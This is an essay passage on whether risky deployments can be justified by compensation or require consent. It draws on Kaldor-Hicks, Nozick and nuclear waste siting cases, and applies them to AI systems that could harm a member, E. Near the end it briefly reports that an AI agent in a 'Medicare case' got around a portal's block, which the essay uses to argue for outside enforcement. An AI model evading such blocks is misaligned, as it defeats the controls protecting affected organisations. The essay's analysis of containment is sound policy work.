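In 1939 the economists Nicholas Kaldor and John Hicks each proposed a test of whether a change is an improvement, and neither test requires anyone to pay compensation. A change passes Kaldor's test if the winners could compensate the losers and still be better off. Deployment passes in the small-loss case, even if E receives nothing, because the winners' gain of 10 is more than E's loss of 6.

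When gains and losses are in money, asking whether the winners could compensate the losers is the same as asking whether the total is positive. Defenders of this test hope that over many decisions everyone wins often enough to come out ahead. That may be true of citizens who benefit from some new roads and suffer from others. But if the same computers are at risk each time, E can't expect to come out ahead, so hypothetical compensation gives E no reason to agree.

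Actual payment also has limits, because a dead patient or an organisation that no longer exists can't collect damages. Nozick suggests that people could sell their right to a payment after death while they are still alive, so that they get at least some benefit from it. He concedes that this wouldn't fully compensate an actual victim. It is a payment for accepting the risk, like higher wages for dangerous jobs, and it is adequate only to the extent that the person is free to turn it down.

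For fatal or irreversible harm, the payment has to come first and the exposed party has to agree to it. Some people would accept a 1 in 100,000 chance of death for a modest sum but refuse a 10% chance at any price. If they refuse, no payment can substitute for their consent. A promise to pay afterwards would be worthless if the disaster were large enough to ruin the developers and their insurers too.

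### Nuclear waste

Governments have for decades asked a few people to accept a long-lasting risk for everyone else. Nuclear reactors supply electricity to whole countries, but the people who live where the waste is stored bear the danger, though they also get jobs.

In 1987, the US Congress decided to study only one site for a permanent nuclear waste repository, Yucca Mountain in Nevada, a state without nuclear power plants. It offered Nevada $10 million a year, rising to $20 million once waste arrived, if the state gave up its right to object. Nevada declined, and it objected in April 2002 after President Bush had approved the site. But the law allowed Congress to override the objection by simple majorities, so the states that wanted to get rid of their waste could outvote Nevada. The House voted to override by 306 to 117, and the Senate by 60 to 39.

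The override didn't produce a repository. Nevada continued to fight the project in court and in Congress, the Obama administration tried to withdraw the licence application in 2010, and Yucca Mountain has never received any waste. In 2012 a federal commission recommended choosing future sites by consent.

Finland's Nuclear Energy Act of 1987 gave the host municipality a veto that parliament couldn't override. The council of Eurajoki voted 20 to 7 for a nuclear waste repository in January 2000, and parliament ratified the project the next year by 159 to 3. Eurajoki had hosted two reactors for about twenty years and depended on them for tax revenue. Posiva, the waste company, had also agreed to rent a manor house from the municipality and to lend it money for a new home for the elderly. The veto applied only to the early decision in principle, so Eurajoki couldn't use it to stop the later construction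 and operating licences.

In 2010, Canada's Nuclear Waste Management Organization invited communities to volunteer to host a nuclear waste repository, and 22 expressed interest. In November 2024 it chose a site in northwestern Ontario, after the township of Ignace and Wabigoon Lake Ojibway Nation had both said they were willing. Wabigoon Lake said it had agreed to further studies but not yet to the repository itself. Agreeing in stages is a practical way to let people refuse later, when they know more.

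Even there, not everyone at risk agreed. Eagle Lake First Nation, which considers the site part of its own territory, went to court because the organisation hadn't treated it as a host. Communities along the transport routes had no say. A group can also consent over the objections of its own minority. In South Bruce, the other finalist, 51.2% of voters supported hosting the repository and 48.8% opposed it. If the organisation had chosen South Bruce, it would have called the community willing.

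These cases suggest that a project can proceed even when communities have a right to refuse it, and can fail even after a refusal is overridden. They don't establish that consent made the difference, because Finland and Canada found places with reasons to agree, while the United States had narrowed its search to a state with few such reasons.

### When money reduces support

The bargaining calculation assumes that money makes people more willing to accept a risk. Economists generally took that for granted. Richard Titmuss claimed in 1970 that paying blood donors undermines their sense of civic duty. But *The Cost of Price Incentives* (Frey and Oberholzer-Gee, 1997) recounts that Kenneth Arrow and Robert Solow both assumed that the effect of a payment adds to the effect of altruism.

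Frey and Oberholzer-Gee surveyed people in Switzerland about a nuclear waste site in their own community. Of 305 residents, 50.8% were willing to accept it, but only 24.6% were when the question included compensation. Solving for Pattern's *Crowding-out* (2013) reports that the amount of compensation made no difference, and that in a second survey, of 206 residents, support fell from 41.0% to 27.4% when compensation was offered.

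If the residents had been holding out for a better price, larger offers should have persuaded more of them. Frey and Oberholzer-Gee prefer the explanation that people who would accept the site as a civic duty stop seeing it that way once they are offered money. However, the residents were answering survey questions, and the size of the drop in acceptance differed a lot between the two samples.

Voters in Nidwalden, the canton where the proposed site lay, rejected the project in 1995 and 2002. A new federal law then took away the cantons' power to block a repository. The Swiss Federal Office of Energy's *Survey into attitudes to radioactive waste* (2008), with 1,026 respondents, found that most citizens wanted a direct share in the decisions.

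A payment to E of between 6 and 10 might therefore not work, even where it should according to the arithmetic. The other members would do better to ask E first whether the risk is acceptable at all, and to offer to replace its vulnerable software as a matter of course. An offer of cash at the start may look like a bribe.

### Keeping a member out of a deployment

The experience with nuclear waste applies only partly to AI. A deployment council would benefit from asking early, agreeing in stages and preserving the right to refuse. But Canada took 14 years to choose a site, and a developer that waited even half as long would be selling an obsolete system. Canada could also turn to another community when one refused, which limited how much any of them could demand. If E's hospitals are the ones at risk, the members can't replace E with someone else. The most important difference is that a repository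 stays in one place, so people can see roughly who will live near it.

The nearest equivalent to choosing another site is to deploy the system only outside E. This is easy if the system can harm E only when someone in E uses it. For example, a developer can decline to sell a medical diagnosis tool in E, and the tool's mistakes will then harm only patients elsewhere. E chooses to give up the benefits, and the others don't need its permission to go ahead.

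Exclusion works badly when harm can cross borders. Closing accounts in E doesn't stop a customer in B from using an agent against E's hospitals, nor does it protect E from a copied model or a disease designed with the model's help. E's hospitals may also depend on a cloud company in A's territory. In these cases the developer has to keep the system away from E's computers as well as from E's customers.

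One way to require consent for agents is to let them contact only computers whose owners have agreed. This is safer than a list of forbidden addresses, because it protects an organisation that has never heard of the agent without the organisation having to do anything. The network has to enforce the list of permitted computers from outside the agent, since the agent in the Medicare case found a way around the portal's own block. This restriction makes the agent much less useful, because the owners of most computers on the internet will never have answered a request for consent.

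Exclusion doesn't have to be perfect to help. Suppose it removes a share q of E's loss in the large-loss case and costs the other members 1 of their combined gain of 10. They can still compensate E if

15(1 − q) ≤ 9,

so q must be at least 40%. If exclusion removes 80% of the loss, E expects to lose 3, and any payment between 3 and 9 leaves nobody worse off. But the figure is only as good as the test behind it. The developer would want to report a high q, so E should have its own people try to reach its computers with the restricted system before it agrees to a price.
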